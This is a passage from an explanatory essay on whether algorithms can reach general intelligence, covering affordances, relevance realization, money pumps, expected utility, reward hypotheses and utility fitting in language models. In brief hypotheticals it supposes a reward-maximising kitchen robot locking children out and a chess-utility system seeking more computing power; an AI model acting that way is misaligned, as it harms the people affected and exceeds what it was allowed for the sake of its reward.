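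Roli and colleagues call the number of uses "indefinite", meaning that nobody can know all the uses in advance, whether or not the number is infinite. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so someone who knows that the block holds down papers can't infer that its corners would break a coconut. *The world is not a theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) makes the stronger claim that set theory does not apply to affordances and that there can therefore be no mathematical theory of them.

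An algorithm, by contrast, starts with a description of objects, properties and rules. A planning program will work out that the block can crack coconuts only if its description includes the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues compare such a program to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all fixed by the bricks' shapes. A child with sticky tape and a cutter can make new pieces that nobody could specify beforehand.

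Roli and colleagues think it doesn't help that a robot can come across things its programmers left out. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot may discover that the block is hard and sharp and that it can slide to the left, but it has no way to tell which discovery matters. If the task takes several steps, none of which follows from the others, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer to its goal, and it depends on "blind luck".

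The argument therefore has four premises:

1. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
2. An algorithm can find only what its starting description contains, openly or implicitly.
3. Organisms find uses that no such description contains.
4. General intelligence requires this ability.

### Picking out what matters

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument from uses to problems in general. Savage's small worlds contain only well-defined problems, but an organism in a large world has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem before solving it. To do so, it must pick out the features that matter, which Jaeger and colleagues call "relevance realization". They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process.

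This is a broad version of the frame problem, which the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a program can work out what an action leaves unchanged without checking everything. When a robot moves a cup to a shelf, the cup's position changes, but its colour and the day of the week do not. A program with a separate rule for each combination of 1,000 facts and 100 kinds of action would need 100,000 rules, nearly all for things that stay the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) recounts how philosophers such as Daniel Dennett turned this technical problem into a wider one about how any agent selects what is relevant.

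Jaeger and colleagues see several obstacles to computing relevance. They can be illustrated with the café owner whose takings have fallen:

- She cannot list everything that might matter, which could include roadworks, a smell from the drains or a rumour.
- Relevant facts have no property in common that she could use to recognise them.
- Finding one relevant fact does not tell her what the others are.
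- If she treats the choice of where to look as another problem to optimise, she needs a list of places to look, then a way to choose that list, and so on for ever.

Rules of thumb don't remove the difficulty, because she would still have to know which one fits. According to Jaeger and colleagues, organisms can pick out what matters because they build and repair themselves and can die, so some things are good or bad for them. Even a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison has a basic form of this ability. A program has nothing at stake, and its goals come from outside it.

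### Can a program find a use that nobody listed?

A program might find a use for an engine block that nobody has listed, even though nobody can list every use. A fixed low-level description can cover things that nobody has described at a higher level. A camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce only a finite number of images, though that number has about 2.4 million digits. The images include every shape the child might cut from a Lego brick, at the camera's resolution. Likewise, a robot arm's possible sequences of motor commands can include ones that crack a coconut on an engine block, even if its engineers never thought of coconuts.

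Roli and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning discovers patterns nobody specified, and reply that the algorithm and training set-up implicitly define the network's possibilities. But if those possibilities include every image a camera can record and every movement an arm can make, the second premise no longer rules out much, because human eyes and muscles also have a fixed range. If they include only the categories that programmers had in mind, the premise is false of systems that learn.

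The remaining problem, search, is serious. Suppose the robot must turn the block, position the coconut and strike, and only one of 100 possible moves works at each stage. Choosing at random, it would need an average of 100³ = 1,000,000 complete attempts. If it could tell after each move whether that move was right, it would need about 300 moves. Even without such feedback, experience with other objects might narrow each stage to five plausible moves, leaving 5³ = 125 sequences. The robot could gain this experience by cracking eggs on bowls and nuts on stones, without ever seeing an engine block.

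Roli and colleagues would say that such a robot had only deduced the answer from what it already knew. But people presumably also use what they know about hard corners, so it is unclear why the same step should count as insight in a person and not in a machine.

A learning system doesn't need anyone to give it a list of relevant facts either. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes how this works in language models. Before training, a network's weights, which set how strongly its parts influence one another, are small and similar, so all the words in a text have about equal influence on its prediction of the next one. Training then moves some weights close to zero, which makes the corresponding circumstances irrelevant, and moves others away from zero. This explains how a program can learn what is relevant from examples, but not how reliable it will be in situations unlike those examples.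 It also weakens the point that relevant facts have no common property, since networks can recognise photographs of cats, which have no simple common property either.

The endless regress is a difficulty for an explicit maximiser that tries to optimise its list of states before doing anything else, but habits of attention can stop it. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's responses as evolved automatisms that its ancestors acquired by trial and error over many generations. A network can also acquire automatisms through trial and error during training. Unlike the bacterium's habits, these don't keep the network alive, but that is a difference in purpose, and a network can pick out the relevant facts without having a life to protect.

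Roli and colleagues cite artificial life, the attempt to evolve digital creatures inside a computer, as evidence. Creatures in a simulation called Avida can become predators or parasites, but such simulations tend to stop growing more complex after a while. Roli and colleagues attribute this to the fixed list of possibilities written into each simulation. They may be right, but these creatures encounter nothing outside the program, whereas a robot or a chatbot receives input from a world that its designers did not write. The failures of artificial life are therefore weak evidence about what robots or chatbots can do.

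### Would the argument rule out the brain?

People find new uses for things, so if brains work by computation, some algorithm can too, and the argument must contain a mistake. Roli and colleagues instead conclude that organisms are not Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and that no algorithm can do everything an organism does. Someone who already thinks the brain is computable can therefore reject the second premise, and the argument gives her little independent reason to change her mind.

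Jaeger and colleagues argue that calling the brain a computer confuses a model with the thing it represents. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing devised the theory of computation as a model of a person calculating by rote, not as a theory of brains or nature. Many physical processes also seem continuous, and few are deterministic in the way algorithms are.

All of this could be true without limiting what machines can do. A computer can simulate a storm even though a storm is not a computation. The simulated storm produces no real rain, but a simulated brain would produce simulated nerve signals that engineers could convert into a robot's movements. Programs can also approximate continuous quantities and use random numbers. To rule out a machine with human abilities, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that no approximation could be good enough, and they accept that algorithms can mimic the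 process at least superficially.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that outward human behaviour is beyond all algorithms. If a person's senses and muscles have limited precision, so that differences below some threshold never matter, then only finitely many sequences of sensations fit into a hundred years. A program could look up a response to each in a finite table. That table would be far larger than the already impossible table that copies AIXI for 44 steps, so this is not a way to build such a program. But if the assumption about precision holds, the algorithm exists, even if nobody knows how to write it.

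*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) raises a different doubt, arguing that if consciousness affects the physical world, no purely computational system can reproduce everything a conscious person causes. The argument depends on a disputed view of consciousness, and reproducing everything a person causes is a higher standard than matching their performance. A mechanical pump can move as much blood as a heart without reproducing everything the heart does. The paper does not deny that computers can do a growing range of tasks well.

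Roli and colleagues compare modelling organisms with Kurt Gödel's work in mathematics, and the comparison suggests that the practical limit might be modest. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Mathematicians can add a missing statement as a new assumption, but the larger system then has gaps of its own. Roli and colleagues think people can likewise always extend a model of an organism to include a newly observed behaviour, but never complete it. They add that statements which don't fit number theory are very rare in practice, and that computer models may reproduce most of what an organism does. People face a similar limit, since no one finds every use of an engine block.

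### Performance or agency?

The fourth premise depends on what general intelligence means. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, many of which require only that a system achieve a wide variety of goals. Roli and colleagues also require a system to choose and refine its goals without human help. A machine plumber that could fix the plumbing in any house but went only where people sent it would meet the broader definitions but not theirs.

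Much of their case concerns this richer kind of agency. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while artificial agents only imitate this. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that a good imitation might be indistinguishable from the real thing. They answer that their account of organisms explains more, including how living things maintain and repair themselves. This may be a good reason to prefer their account, but it doesn't imply that the imitation would perform tasks worse. They also accept that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities".

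*The Embodied Hijack* distinguishes five forms of agency. On its account, language models lack biological agency, which involves maintaining oneself and being vulnerable. They have functional agency, because they can make things happen, and computational agency, because they can solve problems in pursuit of a goal. They only simulate social agency, and they lack moral agency in its core sense.

Critics have also challenged the claim about agency. Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model's weights are such a history, since they record what it learned in training. Two models with the same design but different training can indeed respond differently to the same message.

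*Sense-Making Reconsidered* raises a related dilemma for those who think only living things can make sense of the world. The paper holds that language models have in practice overcome the old problem of common-sense knowledge. Either they make sense of things without a living body, or their command of language doesn't require sense-making. The paper accepts the first option, but a defender of Jaeger and colleagues can accept the second and keep the claim about agency. Competence would then no longer show whether a system has relevance realisation, so a machine without it need not be less competent.

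Roli and colleagues' one prediction about performance, that algorithms cannot improvise as the householder did, is testable. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find unusual uses for objects from their parts and properties. Earlier benchmarks include MacGyver, which sets everyday problems that call for unconventional uses of objects, and EscapeBench, which puts models in simulated escape rooms. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) also tests language models on new uses for everyday objects, and it cites earlier studies in which the latest models did better than smaller ones on other novel tasks.

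Deciding what counts as a new use is hard because a model may have read about somebody doing the same thing. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) proposes two conditions for saying that an agent has gone beyond its original repertoire. Its invention must work on other problems, which rules out a memorised answer, and the agent must not have borrowed it from elsewhere. These conditions would make the second premise much easier to test, because an agent that met them would have added to its own starting description.

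*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) partly agrees with Roli and colleagues. It holds that agents built on language models combine and explore existing ideas but do not transform a field the way the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry did. The agents' most original results also tend to come from original prompts, so the people who wrote those prompts deserve some of the credit. But the paper finds that such agents already produce new, surprising and valuable results. Cracking a coconut on an engine block seems to need only a new combination of familiar facts, and few human jobs require transforming a field.

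There is less direct evidence about relevance. Oka gave 12 language models (one in two versions) a list of ten facts about a city and asked for a route to the library. The facts included delayed trains, an apartment building close to collapse and mimosa in bloom. The models had to say which facts mattered, and then change the route when the path near a café closed. Several commercial models scored consistently well over five attempts, while the small open models' scores varied. However, Oka devised the scoring scheme, and the prompt had already reduced the city to ten facts and a destination. A model that does well on this task can pick out relevant facts from a list, which is easier than noticing something nobody has mentioned.

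### Games whose rules change

A milder view is that current methods fail in open environments but other algorithms might not. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models have a "prediction frame problem" because they depend on their training data and can't keep learning as the contexts and uses of words change. *Six misconceptions about large language models* says that current models have substantial understanding in limited areas and can learn from their immediate context, but don't retain what they learn during use. These are serious weaknesses in a system that has to work in a changing world, but engineers can try to fix them.

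*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes measuring progress with games that involve Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities. The rules, the rewards, the available actions and what the player can observe may all change abruptly at any point. A chess player might find that rooks now move like bishops, or a backgammon player who has never seen draughts might have to play it with the remaining pieces.

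The paper proposes two levels of difficulty. An agent that has learned ordinary chess would first have to play variants with shuffled starting positions, different boards or new pieces. After training on such variants, it would have to play poker and backgammon. It would see perhaps five to ten demonstration games and receive no model of the rules, so it could not search ahead as chess programs do. The paper reports no trials of agents on these games.

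The paper does include a small curve-fitting experiment, in which two standard learning methods were trained on examples with a gap in the middle. On new points outside the gap, their mean squared error was about 0.01. Inside the gap, it was 0.42 for a method based on decision trees and 0.29 for a small neural network. Samothrakis and colleagues think a person would fill in the pattern easily, though they did not test anyone. They also say that symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, would succeed here but becomes impossibly slow as the number of inputs grows. Symbolic regression is also an algorithm, so the experiment shows a weakness of two methods and a shortage of computing power, but doesn't suggest that no algorithm can solve the problem.

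For a fair test, the testers would have to invent new games, because a language model has already read thousands of pages about poker. People would also need to play under the same conditions, because someone who knew only chess and had watched five hands of poker played in silence might play very badly. Some existing tests place agents in unfamiliar games with fixed rules, which measures how well they can work out a new environment. Changing the rules halfway through would also measure how quickly they notice that what they learned is no longer true.

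## Must a generally capable agent maximise utility?

An algorithm that can cope with open environments, if one exists, need not maximise utility. This matters for Naudé's argument, because a flaw in expected utility theory limits AI only if capable AI must follow the theory. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models doesn't settle whether it must, but two other arguments link capability to maximisation more directly. One is that agents with inconsistent preferences give up things they want. The other is that an agent trained to maximise reward in a rich enough world would become generally intelligent.

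### The money pump

A program trades three paintings, A, B and C, and holds one at a time. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap the painting it holds for one it prefers. It starts with painting A and $10, and a dealer offers it three trades.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

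The program has paid $3 to end up where it began, and after two more rounds it will have $1 left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No utility function fits the program's preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the same idea to preferences like those Allais found. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a 50% chance of getting to play, so the independence condition requires the same answer to both.

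A trickster tells someone with these preferences that he will toss a coin. On heads she gets nothing. On tails she gets whatever a switch selects, either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, this gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, and she would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. The coin lands tails. She can now have $1 million for certain, which she prefers, so she pays another penny to move the switch back and ends up two pennies worse off than if she had never touched it.

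Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that avoids defeating itself in these ways will look to us as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities, and that it is reasonable to expect this of advanced AI by default. He presents his examples as illustrations of mathematical theorems, not as proofs.

### From lost pennies to maximising machines

The philosopher Adam Bales examines this reasoning in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He breaks it down into three claims:

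- An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
- Artificial general intelligence will not accept such trades, because its developers, market competition and other AI systems will all push it to become more competent.
- Knowing that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

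Bales rejects all three, although he thinks weaker versions survive. The claim about trades fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate it. For example, an AI system might consider one outcome so terrible that it would pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, whether 10% or one in a trillion. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because if the outcome's utility were finite, a small enough risk would not be worth a penny to avoid. The system's behaviour may be odd, but it doesn't lead to a certain loss. This gap is fairly technical, and Bales points out that formal models of agents without continuity already exist.

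His doubts about whether capable systems will avoid money pumps matter more. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. Suppose three directors rank office sites from best to worst. Alice ranks them X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Presumably boards still vote because nobody exploits these cycles, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

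To run a money pump, a dealer must know the agent's preferences, have the right goods and want to take advantage. A fraudster can more easily lie to the agent, and consistent preferences don't protect against lies. Developers might therefore do better to teach the agent about fraud than to make its preferences consistent. Consistency also takes a lot of computing power. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed list of states quickly becomes intractable, and Bales cites arguments that acting as if one had calculated them is just as hard.

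### Avoiding the pump without a utility function

An agent can also avoid exploitation without a complete ranking of its options. Suppose a woman can't rank teaching on $50,000 a year against nursing on $50,000. She prefers teaching on $50,000 to teaching on $49,000, but she can't rank teaching on $49,000 against nursing on $50,000 either. This means she isn't indifferent between the two original jobs, because if she were, the $1,000 pay cut for teaching would make her choose nursing.

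She might swap teaching on $50,000 for nursing, then swap nursing for teaching on $49,000, and so lose $1,000 a year without making a trade she objected to. She can prevent this loss by always refusing options worse than one she has already given up. Having given up teaching on $50,000, she would refuse to teach for $49,000.

The same rule stops the painting pump after one trade. The program starts with A and $10, and pays $1 to swap A for C, which it prefers. It then refuses to pay another $1 to swap C for B, because that would leave it with B and $8, which it likes less than the A and $10 it gave up. Its preferences are still circular, but the dealer can't use them to take any more of its money.

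Such an agent's choices depend on its history. The woman refuses the teaching job at $49,000 if she once gave up the better-paid one, but might accept it otherwise. No utility function over jobs and salaries alone would reproduce her choices. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no exploitation argument shows that AI systems must have complete preferences. Bales suspects that such an argument does succeed if the aim is only to model the systems' behaviour, but he does not defend this at length.

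### The defenders' reply

Agents with inconsistent preferences can waste resources even if nobody tries to exploit them. Arbital quotes Steve Omohundro's remark that someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will spend a lot of time taking taxis between them.

A hospital administrator might have to choose between a $1,000,000 liver transplant that saves one life and a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. If she buys the transplant instead of ten such machines, she saves one life with money that could have saved thirty. To save as many lives as possible, she must act as if she put a consistent price on a life, even if she would never say so.

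This is a better argument than the money pump, because almost every agent has limited resources. It shows that an agent needs consistent trade-offs to get the most out of a budget. But it assumes the agent already has something definite to maximise, and it covers only decisions that draw on the same resources. For example, a chess program can be extremely good at trading a pawn for a better position without having any preferences about things outside chess.

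Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but replies that a machine much more intelligent than people might make only mistakes that people can't detect, so it would still look consistent to them. Bales similarly expects pressure to be competent to push AI systems towards approximate expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet and where they are in real danger of being exploited. That tendency would not mean that an agent must maximise utility to be generally capable.

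The LessWrong essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* discusses whether von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) agents, which maximise utility, are only one of several stable forms that minds could take. Its tentative example of another form is an economy. In a small village, Anna has $100 and wants a playground, while Ben has $80 and wants a car park. The village builds whichever gets the higher bid, so it builds the playground. But if there is a chance of a flood, Anna spends $60 on sandbags. When the flood doesn't come, she has only $40 left to bid, so the village builds the car park. The possibility of a flood has changed what the village chooses in dry weather, which violates the independence axiom. Yet real economies have become steadily better at producing what people want.

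The example shows that a capable system need not have a fixed utility function, though its members might each have one. A commenter on the essay replies that agents which care only about the distant future will outcompete the rest, other things being equal. This is almost true by definition, because the commenter measures success by an agent's effect on the distant future. The essay's author adds that such an agent might want to create others with different motives. For instance, a mind that wanted to map one branch of mathematics might get more out of researchers who enjoyed mathematics in general, because it would not have to supervise them. An agent that had less effect on the distant future than its competitors could still do most human jobs.

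### Is reward enough?

The other argument starts from how engineers train agents. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other animals that might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them without breaking them, and perhaps encourage children to make less mess. Its designers would not need to make perception, memory and social skill separate goals.

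Silver and colleagues think that general intelligence could arise in the same way, from a single reward in a single sufficiently complex environment. The choice of reward might not matter much, and even one based on battery life might be enough. Their proposal also avoids part of Savage's problem, because the agent doesn't need a list of states. It has limited memory, learns by trial and error, and has to act while its environment keeps changing.

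Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or –1 for a loss. From this alone it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The same method worked for chess and the Japanese game shogi. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these environments are far narrower than the natural world.

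If an environment gives the highest reward only to agents that can use language, then a perfect maximiser in that environment can use language, almost by definition. It is much less certain that a real learning system would learn to do so. Silver and colleagues conjecture that it would, but they give no guarantee about how much experience it would need, and they accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments. The reward may also not require the ability. The kitchen robot could keep the kitchen spotless by locking the children out, so it would never need to learn to talk to them.

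A reply in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that it is asserted repeatedly without specific evidence. This criticism of the near-tautology is fair, but the conjecture about learning systems is testable.

Even if reward is enough for general intelligence, it may not be necessary. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, say that large language models have reached "a sweeping level of generality" after training on huge amounts of human data. In much of that training, the models learned to predict text rather than to pursue a goal in an environment. In 2021, Silver and colleagues doubted that this kind of training would be enough for the full range of linguistic abilities, because no collection of text could cover every unforeseen use of language, such as coordinating the response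 to a new disease.

The 2025 essay predicts that a new generation of agents will acquire superhuman capabilities by learning mostly from their own experience. In effect, it treats experience as the way AI will get beyond what people already know, and no longer as the only source of general ability. It is hard to test these two explanations against each other using current systems, because the latest "reasoning" language models also use reinforcement learning, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes.

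### Which goals can a reward express?

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If that were true, any system that could achieve all the goals people have would, at least implicitly, be maximising expected reward.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, some utility function over histories represents them. The reward for each step could then be how much that step raises the utility of the history so far. But the agent might have to remember its whole history to calculate this reward.

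Engineers usually want a reward that depends only on the latest step, known as a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition, which lets us write the utility of a history as

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is one step, h is everything that follows, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the rest counts. If r(t) is 2 and γ(t) is 0.9, for example, a future worth 10 becomes worth 11 when the step comes before it, and a future worth 4 becomes worth 5.6. The gap between them has shrunk from 6 to 5.4. A step can shrink the gap or remove it altogether, but it can never reverse the order.

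Some reasonable goals violate this condition. Suppose a museum has two doors and wants its robot guard to use a different one on its second round from the one it used on its first. The ranking of the doors on the second round then has to depend on the first choice, and no Markov reward can express this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem in a case with this structure. It also provides efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can express a given task and construct the reward if it can. The museum can solve its problem by letting the robot see which door it used last and rewarding it for switching.

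Their other counterexamples concern behaviour that never occurs. A householder might want a robot that stays out of the cellar but would turn on the light if it went in. A robot that stays out but would leave the light off produces the same history, so any reward based on what happens is the same for both. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that two policies with the same outcomes are equally good.

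Goals with several parts can also break the original four conditions. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) make this kind of argument against Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (a scalar is a single number). Bowling and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and they show that a limit on an average can violate independence. For example, the taxi's owner might want as much income as possible, provided that passengers are not late on average.

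| Plan | Average income | Average arrival | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | on time | yes |
| B | $10 | 10 minutes late | no |
| C | $0 | 10 minutes early | yes |
| Toss a coin between A and C | $2.50 | 5 minutes early | yes |
| Toss a coin between B and C | $5 | on time | yes |

The owner prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss with B to the one with A. A trickster could get her to pay to change plans before the toss, then pay again to change back if C doesn't come up. She could avoid this by sticking to the plan she chose before the toss, or by making her preferences consistent by replacing the limit with a price for each minute of lateness. But firms often work with such limits, and a taxi service could respect one and still be very good at its job.

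Caution can also require memory. Suppose an agent receives $0 or $1 with equal probability, then chooses between another $0 and another $1. If it always takes the dollar, its total averages $1.50 with a variance of 0.25. If it takes the dollar only when the first payment was $0, its total is always $1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the second policy, but it can follow that policy only if it remembers the first payment. As with the museum guard, a reward can produce the right behaviour if the agent's observations include what happened before.

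Many of the limits on reward therefore disappear if the agent's observations contain enough of its past. But the claim that an agent maximises utility becomes less informative as the utility function is allowed to depend on more of the agent's history.

### Every policy maximises something

Bales objects that knowing an agent maximises utility does not help us predict its behaviour, because every agent acts as if it maximised some utility function. For any fixed policy, we can define a function that assigns 1 to every history the policy can produce and 0 to all others. The policy is then certain to score 1, which is the highest possible score.

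Imagine a robot that presses a left or right button, sees a light that is equally likely to be green or red, and then presses a button again. It always presses left first, then presses right if the light is green and left if it is red. There are eight possible histories, and the robot's policy can produce only left–green–right and left–red–left. Those two get a utility of 1, and the other six get 0.

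| Policy | Utility if green | Utility if red | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right after green or left after red | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Left, then right after either light | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left, then left after either light | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Left, then left after green or right after red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot maximises this function perfectly, but whatever it pressed, we would have written a function that it maximised. We also can't use the function to predict anything new. If somebody bumps the robot and it presses right first, every history that can follow has a utility of 0, so the function gives us no reason to expect one button over the other next. It doesn't cover a blue light or a third press. We had to know what the robot would do in every situation before we could write the function.

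Even the program that lost $3 on paintings counts as a maximiser by this method, if we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it pays three times and gets A back. Bales makes the same point about an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. It might value each fruit or vegetable differently at different times. Competent and self-defeating agents both maximise utility in this sense, although the exploitation argument was supposed to separate them.

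The as-if reading doesn't support Naudé's argument either. If every policy maximises some utility function, then maximising utility in this sense can't confine an agent to small worlds. Otherwise it would confine a plumber too, since we could write such a function for whatever policy she follows.

### What would make the claim informative?

The claim that an agent maximises utility is substantive only if we restrict its utility function before we look at the behaviour we want to predict. The function should be fairly simple, apply to outcomes described in advance, and stay the same across situations. We also have to restrict the agent's probabilities. Otherwise, if someone walks into a storm without an umbrella, we can explain it by saying either that she likes getting wet or that she was sure it would stay dry.

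Suppose a delivery program pays $2 to save ten minutes but refuses to pay $4. A simple hypothesis is that it values each minute at a constant amount between 20 and 40 cents. It should then pay $5 to save half an hour but refuse to pay $15. If it does the opposite in another city, or when a customer words the request differently, the hypothesis is wrong. We could keep the hypothesis by allowing a different value for every city and every wording, but then it would no longer predict what the program does in a new city or with a new wording.

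A utility function that covers a wider range of outcomes supports stronger predictions about an agent's behaviour. Bales gives the example of a system that gains one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many. We might expect such a system to seek more computing power to play more games. We could not expect this of an ordinary chess program just because it is good at winning its current game. An agent may trade money against time consistently when choosing delivery routes but have no stable way to weigh speed against a customer's privacy. Anyone who calls it a utility maximiser therefore has to specify which outcomes and situations they mean.

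## Do today's AI agents behave like utility maximisers?

Most of today's AI agents are language models that developers trained partly to maximise reward, but the agents may not act as maximisers themselves. Researchers have tested this by asking models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, checking whether they do their best at a task, and measuring how much of their error is random. In a fixed setting, a model's answers usually fit a utility function quite well. But the fitted utilities change with the setting, and they predict little about how hard the model will work.

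### From predicting text to using tools

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, using the loss that Naudé treats as negative utility. The trained network can plausibly continue almost any text, including an argument for either side of a question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe a language model at this stage as a dynamical system and not an optimiser. The model moves from one state to the next, and developers have to train it further before it steers towards a goal.

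They do this with reinforcement learning, giving the model tasks such as repairing faulty programs and using a test or another model to set the reward. Suppose a model can start a repair by running the program's tests, which leads to success 80% of the time, or by editing the code straight away, which succeeds 40% of the time. If s is the strength of its tendency to run the tests, the probability that it does so is

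p = 1 / (1 + exp(–s))

On average, each round of a standard training rule raises s by the step size × p × (1 – p) × (0.8 – 0.4). If s starts at 0 and the step size is 10, p rises from 50% to 73% after one round, 86% after two and 91% after three.

The two success rates determine how far training pushes the model, but the network doesn't have to contain them. The trained network can run the tests nine times out of ten without predicting its chances of success or comparing 0.8 with 0.4. Training might also produce a network that does predict and compare, since that could be a good way to earn reward on some tasks.

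Finally, the developers put the model in a harness, which is software that runs tools for it. Suppose the café owner asks an agent why her takings have fallen. The harness gives the model her question and a list of tools. The model writes a request to open the sales records, and the harness opens them and adds their contents to the text. The model might then save a note that takings fell on dry days too, search the local news and find the road closure. The network's weights usually stay the same while it does this. At each step, the network only calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software picks from them. The agent can find the road closure even though nobody listed it as a state or gave it a probability beforehand.

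### Agents that plan with a learned model

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that DeepMind described in 2020, is much closer to an explicit maximiser. It starts without a model of how the game responds to its moves, and learns one that predicts the reward from a move and the value of the position that follows. It uses this model to search through many possible continuations before it acts. Suppose one move has a predicted reward of 1 and leads to a position worth 5, another has a predicted reward of 0 and leads to a position worth 8, and the value of the next position is multiplied by 0.9. The moves score 5.5 and 7.2, so the search favours the second. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and also did very well on 57 Atari video games.

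The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learn a model of their environment, but use it mostly for practice. A policy tries out actions in futures imagined by the model and learns which ones bring reward. In the actual environment, the agent follows this policy without searching. The third version handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It also learned, without human examples, to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long series of steps from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe.

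These agents have mostly worked in games and simulated control tasks, although a real four-legged robot also learned to walk in about an hour using a version of Dreamer. Minecraft is more open than Go because each game has a new landscape, but the researchers still fixed the available actions and rewarded each step towards the diamond. Designers therefore don't have to list the states for a planning agent, but the agent still needs a reward that somebody can specify and measure.

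### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

A language model has no built-in reward to inspect when it is running, so researchers have to infer its utilities from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of two outcomes they preferred. They usually repeated each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and combined the answers.

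Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the researchers used a version of utility that varies at random. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) – μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. If the mean utilities are 1 and 0 and each variance is 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model should choose the first option 76% of the time. If each variance is only 0.1, it should do so 99% of the time.

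A single pair of outcomes can't test the formula, because some utilities will always fit. Suppose all the variances are 1, and an agent chooses a kayak over a parrot 76% of the time and a parrot over a horse 76% of the time. The kayak's utility must be 2 higher than the horse's, so the agent should choose the kayak over the horse 92% of the time. If it doesn't, those utilities are wrong. With hundreds of outcomes and far more comparisons, the formula could easily fail to fit.

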